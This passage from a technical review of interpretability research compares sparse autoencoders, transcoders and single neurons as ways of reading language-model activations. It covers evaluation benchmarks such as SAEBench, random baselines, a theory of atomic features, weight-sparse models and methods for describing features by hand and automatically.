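H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activations. If these are 2.5, 2.8 and 10, the score is (10 − 2.8) ÷ (10 − 2.5) = 0.96. The score is close to 1 mainly because zeroing a whole layer raises the loss so much. The reconstruction still raises the loss by 0.3, which means that the model typically gives the correct token about a quarter less probability.

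Most such tests replace the activations at one site. Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in their 18-layer model at once, which is harder because errors build up from layer to layer. With their largest CLT, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. They left out prompts that the original model got wrong and those where it was more than 80% confident, so the match on ordinary text may be different.

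A perfect result on all three measures would not show that the features are meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly. It would have a separate feature for each vector, so the features would not show what the vectors have in common.

An experiment with artificial data shows that the problem also arises in dictionaries of ordinary size. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made up 3,200 "true" features, each a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions, and generated vectors that combined about 20 of them at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE on these vectors, each with exactly 3,200 features and an L0 of 20. When some true features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance.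 But the TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the true features. JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK (a version of TopK that lets the number of active features vary between tokens) recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

This test may be harsher than real conditions because it packs 20 active features into 100 dimensions, whereas an SAE for Gemma 2 2B typically uses about 100 features in 2,304 dimensions. Still, it shows that a set of mostly wrong features can produce a respectable reconstruction.

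### Splitting, absorption, dead features and instability

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives an example of feature splitting in SAEs trained on an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature was active on 88–100% of the inputs beginning with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In a dictionary of 2,048, the closest feature was active on every "ah" input but on only 24–39% of inputs in each of the other three groups, which had their own features. Someone looking for "begins with a" in the larger dictionary would have to find several features and combine them.

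In absorption, as in the earlier "elephant" example, the general feature still exists but doesn't activate on some of the inputs it should cover. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for "starts with S" that might be active on 95% of tokens starting with S and fail on an arbitrary 5%. A monitor that relied on the feature would miss those exceptions, and its user couldn't tell this from the feature's description.

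Dead features are a simpler fault, since they waste space without misleading anyone. Korznikov and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was active less than once per million tokens. Only 0.1% of features were dead in a fully trained SAE, but only 1% were dead in an SAE whose encoder was random, so a low share of dead features is weak evidence of quality.

Dictionaries also change between training runs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared about 30% of their features. A feature for flattery, say, may appear in one dictionary but have no match in a second trained on the same data. The features may be arbitrary, or the model may have many more real features than either dictionary can hold, so that each run finds a different selection.

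### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test dictionaries on what people want to do with them. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. The SAEs decomposed the residual stream at one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model. The benchmark has eight tests:

| Test | What it involves |
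|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Put the reconstruction into the model and measure its predictions |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a feature, then predict from the description where it will be active |
| Sparse probing | Choose a few features for a known concept, such as sentiment, and train a classifier on those alone |
| Absorption | Look for words on which a first-letter feature fails and other features make up for it |
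| RAVEL | Swap feature values between two tokens, for example so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French |
| Unlearning | Suppress features linked to hazardous biology and check that other knowledge survives |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier that confuses profession with gender, delete the gender features and see whether it improves |
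| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Delete the features for one class and check that classifiers for other classes still work |

The standard measures did not reliably predict the test results. Matryoshka SAEs recovered less of the loss than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at the same sparsity, but in the usual range of L0 they scored best on the absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP tests. The standard measures still had some use, since the original ReLU design did worst on loss recovered and was also worse than the others on several tasks. They were least helpful for choosing between the better designs.

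Dictionary size had mixed effects too. Larger dictionaries scored better on loss recovered and descriptions, but absorption became clearly worse in every design except Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting causes this. No L0 was best for everything. A low L0 often made features easier to interpret, but a high one reduced absorption, so they suggest 50–150 as a compromise.

Two of the tests behind the Matryoshka result, SCR and TPP, now look unsound. Chanin audited six of SAEBench's measures by repeating them with new random seeds, tracking them during training and applying them to artificial data with known features. At the largest setting, which deletes 500 features, SCR and TPP scores fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. On the artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR at its standard setting than 11 of 35 trained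 SAEs. TPP was also very noisy. With 50 features deleted, its average score was 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by 0.083 before the difference was reliable.

The remaining tests that favour Matryoshka SAEs are absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Chanin found RAVEL's combined score fairly stable and did not audit the absorption test. Matryoshka SAEs probably do have an advantage on Gemma 2 2B, but fewer tests support it than first appeared. Their advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M.

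The audit also shows that similar dictionaries are hard to compare. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs three times each. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the four versions with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. For many of the rest, a different version scored best in each round of training. Reconstruction error separated the SAEs most clearly, but it does not measure whether their features are meaningful. The best of the task measures was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

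### Comparisons with random baselines

A score is easier to interpret if one knows what a dictionary could get without learning good features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with one part held random:

- With a frozen decoder, each feature's direction was a random vector that never changed. The encoder could still learn when to activate the feature.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction could move during training, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point had to stay at or above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions of length 1.)
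- With a frozen encoder, the pattern that each feature looked for was random. Training could set only its threshold and the direction it wrote.

The table compares them with fully trained SAEs on three measures. The first row is for JumpReLU SAEs and the other two are for BatchTopK.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, L0 of 160 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
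| Sparse probing with one feature, L0 of 225 | 0.70 | not given | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL, L0 of 160 or more | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 (at 160) |

Description scores were also close, at 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. (These scores have problems of their own: Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, shows that simple rules can beat a judge on some test sets without using the description.)

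Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but this is mainly true of the soft-frozen one. The baselines with fully frozen parts were much worse at reconstruction and at RAVEL's edits. A soft-frozen decoder can still learn a great deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can be the sum of 0.8 times the starting vector and 0.6 times any perpendicular direction learned in training. Its similarity to the learned direction is then 0.6, whereas two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

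The frozen decoder did as well as the trained SAE on sparse probing. This isn't very surprising, because the test uses feature activations, which come from the encoder, and this baseline's encoder was still trained. The frozen encoder is the fairer comparison, and it scored 0.65. Karvonen and colleagues got the same score on that layer from raw coordinates of the residual stream, without an SAE. So learning helped, but only by about 0.05, on a scale where guessing scores 0.50. As Korznikov and colleagues note, a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain some that match a given concept by luck.

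Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and prepared several versions of each:

- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
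- the same, but keeping the trained token vectors at the input and output
- as a control, the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, so that the word "paper" looked different each time

They trained TopK SAEs on every version, with 32 active features per token and 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar. In the smallest models, the randomised versions had lower description scores than the trained ones, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

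The control suggests that a random model scores well because random weights still process a word in much the same way each time it appears, which lets an SAE find a feature for that word. One feature from an untrained model was accurately described as active on "papers", but this described the input text rather than anything the model had learned to compute.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate the two cases. For each feature, they took the texts that activated it most strongly, calculated the share of activation that fell on each distinct token, and computed the entropy of those shares:

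entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on four tokens has an entropy of 2. Average entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as expected if features became more abstract. It stayed lower in the randomised models and did not rise in this way. However, high entropy alone is not a sign of quality, because the control had the highest entropy. Some features of the trained model had both high entropy and a good description score.

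If a random baseline passes a test, passing that test is not enough to establish that a dictionary has found what the model learned. A trained SAE's features may still be meaningful, since a trained model and a random one could both contain word features, and the trained model could contain much else. Both groups of researchers say this about their own results. Researchers should therefore report the gap between a dictionary and its baselines instead of the raw score, and choose a baseline that randomises the part under test.

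### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues take up the question behind these disputes, whether there is a definite set of features to find. Their theory starts from the assumption that a model's vector for a text x is a sum of a few basic parts:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Each a is a fixed direction, and each z is the strength of one concept in the text, such as how much the text is about tennis. M may be very large, but at most K of the strengths are above zero for any one text. In the theory, these basic concepts are called atoms.

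If the atoms occur in enough different combinations, no other dictionary can rebuild the vectors with as few features. Peng and colleagues proved that a smaller dictionary that still rebuilds every vector exactly must use at least 2K features on some texts. In the earlier example, if a dictionary replaced "red" and "triangle" with a single "red triangle" feature, it would need another feature to cancel the triangle when representing a red circle. It would be no smaller and would need more active features.

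Real dictionaries are smaller than M and only approximate, so the researchers proved a second result for them. Let pᵢ be the share of texts that contain atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. A good enough dictionary of size m then recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so a larger dictionary should keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, a dictionary of 10,000 features is sure to recover only on the order of 100 atoms, although simulated SAEs recovered many more.

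"Good enough" is also hard to achieve, because the dictionary's error must be within a constant factor of the best possible and its sparsity must be right. In the artificial data that Korznikov and colleagues used, the true features would have given zero error, but the SAEs' error was far from zero. The SAEs' poor recovery of those features therefore does not contradict the theorem, but it shows that training may fail to produce a dictionary to which the theorem applies.

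Peng and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions on two large embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs in nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, and counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

1. Many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Of the features in the dictionaries of 4,096, 72.6% for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the other had a match in all five larger sizes.
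2. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share features. Between 26% and 59% matched across five collections of text. For principal component analysis, whose directions depend heavily on the data, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to 0.
3. A large enough dictionary should contain both general and specific features. Across three hierarchies (word beginnings, places and species), recovery at every level was best in the two largest sizes.

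The third result shows that a general feature lost through splitting can return. In the dictionary of 131,072 features, a general "begins with a" feature was active on 93–100% of each of the four groups, alongside separate features for "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". Peng and colleagues explain this with a family of three atoms, "pet", "dog" and "cat". If a dictionary has room for one feature, it learns a general pet feature. With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no single feature is active on all pets. With room for three, it can learn each atom separately.

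However, size may not be the main cause. The larger dictionaries were also allowed 128 active features per text, compared with 32 in the small ones. When the researchers allowed 128 at every size, the general feature no longer disappeared at the middle sizes. Too low an L0 may therefore cause much of the splitting that people have attributed to large dictionaries. This agrees with SAEBench, where absorption fell as L0 rose.

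These results are good evidence that many features are more than accidents of training. Two separately chosen sets of random directions would almost never match at 0.7 in thousands of dimensions, so a dictionary with a frozen random decoder would fail this test even though it does well on sparse probing. The figure of about 30% for different seeds does not necessarily conflict with these results, because common features were more likely to persist and much of a large dictionary consists of rare ones.

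Stability does not show that a model uses a feature, though. A randomised transformer might also yield the same word features each time, because the words in the text stay the same. Peng and colleagues did not include a randomised transformer as a control in their main tests. They also treated the features of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for the true atoms when they analysed how the features of smaller dictionaries split.

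They also tested only embedding models, which produce a single vector per text for comparing and finding texts. A language model's residual stream changes at every layer and token, and carries whatever the model needs to predict what comes next. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. Until someone does, the claim that large SAEs trained on chat models contain stable atoms is mostly extrapolation.

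## Whether to use single neurons instead of learned features

A dictionary takes time to train, rebuilds activations imperfectly and changes from one training run to the next. Researchers can avoid all three problems by studying the MLP's own neurons, which are already part of the model and need neither training nor a stand-in network. Ameisen and colleagues say that neurons can replace transcoder features in their tracing method and still give useful insights. Researchers turned to learned features because neurons seemed polysemantic, but several studies from 2026 argue that this problem is smaller than the field believed.

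The neurons in these studies differ slightly from those in the simple MLP described earlier. Most current models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two input vectors, **g** and **u**, and its activation is

a = SiLU(**g** · x) × (**u** · x)

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. It maps strongly negative numbers almost to zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative. If **g** · x is 3 and **u** · x is −2, the activation is about 2.86 × −2 = −5.7. The neuron then adds −5.7 times its fixed output vector **w** to the residual stream. A gated neuron can therefore have opposite effects when its activation is strongly positive and when it is strongly negative. Some researchers treat these two "poles" as separate units.

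### Circuits built from neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with SAE features on subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has". They used four sentence templates, each with 300 pairs of sentences for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it. One sentence in each pair had a singular subject and the other had a plural subject.

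The researchers scored each neuron by how much it contributed to *m*, the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, set all the others to their average activations and measured how much of the difference remained:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) ÷ (m_model − m_none)

Here m_model is the difference in the normal model, and m_none is the difference when every neuron is at its average. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but sets only the circuit's neurons to their averages. A good circuit has a faithfulness near 1 and a completeness near 0. For example, if m_model is 4 and m_none is 0, and the circuit alone gives 3.8 and the rest of the model gives 0.2, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

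Earlier comparisons represented neurons by the MLP's output vector, in which the matrix W₂ has already mixed them together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before W₂ and got circuits about 100 times smaller. SAE features still gave slightly smaller circuits until the researchers also changed the scoring method. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs, which can be noisy in deep models. Their replacement, RelP, treats each nonlinear operation as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value on the current input, and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures, and the neuron circuits were as small as those made of SAE features.

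Agreement in templated sentences is a simple task. The SAEs also came from one suite, Llama Scope, so a better dictionary might have performed better. However, Arora and colleagues found supporting results on two Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope SAEs.

They also asked the chat version of Llama a harder question: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic researchers had earlier used CLT features to trace the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku. From the 257 neurons that automatic tracing returned in Llama, they picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in the earlier work, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Rescaling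 just one "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons act as described. But there are 234 other neurons, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many for a person to interpret easily.

### Whether neurons are really polysemantic

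A small circuit is useful only if someone can describe its neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread the main evidence that neurons can't be described. Cammarata had co-written the essay *Zoom In*, which described a car feature in the image model InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and took this as a case of superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons, as some later part would have to if the model were storing the car feature there.

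Many neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed to respond to arbitrary mixtures of concepts. Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons responded to broader concepts rather than to mixtures of unrelated ones. For example, a single neuron might respond to all cars, while a larger model had neurons for many specific kinds.

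For language models, Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's original function extends to related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs were unrelated.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood. Studies in 2023 had found neurons much harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues' rater could not form any hypothesis about the median neuron in their one-layer model, and an OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

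The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, and on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Counting each pole separately also makes neurons look cleaner, because a neuron with unrelated jobs at its two poles counts as two clean units. The 2023 studies also used different models, so better tools may not explain all of the improvement.

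Cammarata's colleagues then tested neurons more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero on each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2.5, this rise would mean that it typically gave the correct token about 7% less probability.

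Tigges and colleagues investigated how many functions a neuron had by tracing which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later ones used the result. They grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. This method can group inputs that look unrelated if the model uses them in the same way. It can also reveal exceptions, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

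AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts.
- The judge also simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these into the model in place of the real ones recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that could be restored.
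- The descriptions helped to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy. Even a vague description such as "American places" would help distinguish passages about Colorado from random text, though not from passages about Utah. The simulation is more demanding because it requires predicting the right activation strength at each token and also checks the effect on the model. But it covers only strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. Writing new texts tests whether a description holds beyond the examples it was based on.

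How far these results generalise depends on the texts used to obtain them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The request is reasonable because one purpose of interpretability is to predict how models will behave in unfamiliar situations.

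### What a neuron contributes to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron's output adds to the residual stream, as well as what activates the neuron. They also tested three common objections to using neurons.

Many neurons are active on several unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It promoted the token "John" in both cases, which explains why it was active for both. The neuron's automated description covered only when it was active and did not mention John. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

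This result doesn't rule out polysemanticity as Barez and colleagues define it. The "John" neuron is active for two distinct concepts, and suppressing it could affect answers about both. But a researcher tracing either answer would need only the description "promotes John". The 1% figure also covers only what a neuron adds in a single case, so it would exclude a neuron that contributed one concept on some inputs and an unrelated one on others.

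The second objection is that a model represents the same concept differently in different layers, which would make it hard to relate neurons in one layer to those in another. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers.

The third objection is that a model spreads each fact over many neurons. In their tests, they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, which partly supports the objection. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so each part of the explanation was readable, although there were many parts.

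### The case for learned features

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared neurons with single-layer and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). They set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero, tried a range of thresholds, and measured how well the remaining neurons reproduced the model and how interpretable they were. CLTs did better than single-layer transcoders on every measure, and both did substantially better than neurons.

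Arora and colleagues object that this comparison omitted the simplest alternative, running the same tracing method on all the neurons without a threshold. The threshold may also have put neurons at a disadvantage. In a model with gated MLPs, zeroing everything below a positive threshold would remove strong negative activations as well as weak activations, and the "John" neuron works entirely through negative activations. Ameisen and colleagues used a threshold because they found that neurons are easier to interpret at higher activations. For the graph comparisons, they chose one at which neurons scored about as well on interpretability as their smallest dictionaries. The result therefore shows that keeping only the more readable activations loses more of the computation than a transcoder does, but leaves open how neurons would perform if researchers kept them all and picked out the important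 ones for each prompt.

CLTs also have the advantage of giving short graphs, but these can leave out detail. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders showed a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which Ameisen and colleagues' CLT merged. The CLT's graph also didn't show how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers. If the original model works the way the single-layer transcoders showed, the shorter explanation is less faithful.

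The number of neurons needed per token also grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Tigges and colleagues' sparsity test to 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew faster than the share fell, so the number needed per token rose.

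| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The same study qualifies the result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Besides the experts that the router chooses, this model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With the shared expert's neurons included, their method kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12%.

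Routing may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If the router sends an expert only certain kinds of token, the expert's neurons can respond only to those. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

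### Whether the two sides measure the same thing

The two neuron counts can both be right, because much of the apparent conflict comes from counting different things. Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons are the ones that decide between two forms of a verb. Their count excludes neurons that support both forms equally, such as any that signal that a verb should come next, because these can stay at their average activations. The 286,000 neurons counted in the largest Gemma 3 model are all those it needs to predict an ordinary token almost as well as usual.

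Cammarata's 90% figure is about how many functions a neuron has, so it doesn't measure how many neurons a prediction needs. Even if every neuron were easy to interpret, a model could still use far too many of them for anyone to follow. A CLT has far fewer active units, on the order of a hundred features per token, but this is partly because it reproduces the model's predictions imperfectly and leaves more out. A fair comparison would count how many neurons and how many features are needed to reach the same accuracy on the same texts.

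The two sides may also be talking about different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a model to compress concepts in the residual stream but not in its neurons. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression much more because the neurons of every layer write to it, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference between concepts. Linsefors also cites as evidence a parameter decomposition that found fewer active MLP components than the model had neurons. If this view is right, neurons may be readable even though residual stream coordinates are not, and SAEs trained on the residual stream would still be useful.

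Neurons are a sensible place to start when explaining one behaviour in an open model, especially if nobody has trained a transcoder for that model. Arora and colleagues also recommend neurons as a standard baseline for new dictionary methods. A transcoder is worth using when a short graph matters more than an exact one. Researchers who want to know what the residual stream contains at a given point still need an SAE or a probe.

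### Training a model to have readable neurons

Another option is to train the model so that its neurons are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by making most of a model's weights zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

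The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall prediction loss.

In one task, the model had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another had a positive activation for a double mark and a negative activation for a single one. An attention head in a later layer used the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determined which mark the model produced. The circuit had nine connections.

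Another circuit tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the explanation predicted an error even in models not trained to be readable.

The method requires too much computation for large models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The researchers have also not managed to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some concepts are still spread over several units that also have other functions, especially in harder tasks.

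To study existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with "bridges" that translated activations between them. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder that uses the sparse model's residual stream as its features, so applying this approach to an existing model again means training a stand-in for it.

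## How to describe a feature by hand and automatically

Researchers first described neurons and features by hand. Language models now write most descriptions because one dictionary can contain millions of features, and the models use much the same evidence as a person would.

### Labelling by hand

A researcher who labels a feature usually looks at four things:

- the texts that activate it most strongly, with the activation marked on each token
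- a sample of texts that activate it more weakly
- the output tokens that it promotes and suppresses most
- the features that feed into it and the features it affects, if someone has traced these links

Features in the early and late layers are the easiest to label and often need only one of these. An input feature responds to particular tokens, so the texts that activate it are enough to label it. An output feature promotes particular tokens, and the texts that activate it may look unrelated until the researcher checks which tokens it promotes. Ameisen and colleagues start their labels for output features with "say", as in "say DAG" for the features that completed the acronym in the earlier example.

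Features in the middle layers need all four. The texts that activate such a feature may share only an abstract property, and the list of tokens it promotes may show little because much of its effect on the output passes through later features.

For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues could run the model on every possible problem instead of a sample of texts. They plotted each feature's activation on a grid, with one number on each axis. A feature for a particular sum appears as a diagonal line, because all pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal. A feature that depends on the last digits appears as a set of regularly spaced points. One such feature was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The plot fully describes when a feature is active within two-digit addition, but few other tasks have few enough possible inputs for this method.

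Weaker activations are a useful check on a label. Bricken and colleagues included them in 2023 when they compared features with neurons in their one-layer model. One of the researchers rated both without knowing which was which. For each unit (a feature or neuron), the rater read texts from 11 equal bands between zero and its highest activation, then formed a hypothesis about it. The score, out of 14, depended on the rater's confidence, how specific the hypothesis was, and how well it fitted the texts and the tokens the unit promoted. Across 412 bands from 162 features and neurons, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

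Hypotheses fitted the upper activation bands better than the lower ones. For example, 98% of the tokens that activated an Arabic-script feature above 5 were in Arabic script, but only 25% of those that barely activated it were. A label based on the strongest activations would therefore be wrong about most of the weakest ones.

Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable, though they give no figures for this. They also found that even imperfect labels for the abstract features revealed a good deal of structure in their graphs.

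### What the chosen texts can hide

A description of a feature is only as good as the texts it is based on, and these can be misleading. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed this in 2021 in *An interpretability illusion for BERT*, a study of an early language model. Within any one dataset, the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly often shared a clear theme, so the neuron seemed to stand for a single, simple concept. But the theme changed when the researchers took the sentences from a different dataset.

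Suppose that a unit's activation is the sum of two readings, one for how much a text is about sport and one for how much it is about law. In a collection of match reports, the sport reading varies from 0 to 5 and the law reading stays near 0, so the 20 texts with the highest activations are all about sport. In a collection of court judgments, the top 20 are all about law. Each set of examples looks consistent but leads to a wrong description. Mixing the collections should reveal both themes, unless one collection is so much larger that it fills the top 20.

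In their survey of the field, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) conclude from the BERT study that, in general, the concepts in a dataset limit the descriptions anyone can write. This applies to both human and automatic descriptions, and to both neurons and learned features. They add that most work so far has used English text.

### The automatic procedure

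The basic procedure starts from the stored texts and activations that extraction produces, and has four steps:

1. Choose some texts to show the explainer, the language model that will write the description. The simplest choice is the 10 or 20 that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Mark the activations in these texts, for example by putting the active words in double braces, as in "we won't {{stop}} here".
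3. Prompt the explainer with instructions, one or more solved examples and the marked texts, and ask what the active words have in common.
4. Keep the short text that it returns as the feature's description.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) made the method popular. It used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and scored each description by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had a description that scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than those written by people. Scores rose when a stronger model wrote the descriptions, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

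*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested these descriptions more strictly. It treated each one as a claim that the neuron was active on every text about a concept and on no others. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates. The researchers also changed the neurons' activations, and found little or no sign that the model relied on those neurons to process the described concepts.

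The poor results were partly due to the neurons, which are often hard to sum up in a phrase. Within months, Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. were applying the procedure to SAE features instead. Paulo, Mallen et al. (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, then built an open-source pipeline for dictionaries too large for people to label. According to Feldhus and Kopf, they used it on SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B as explainers.

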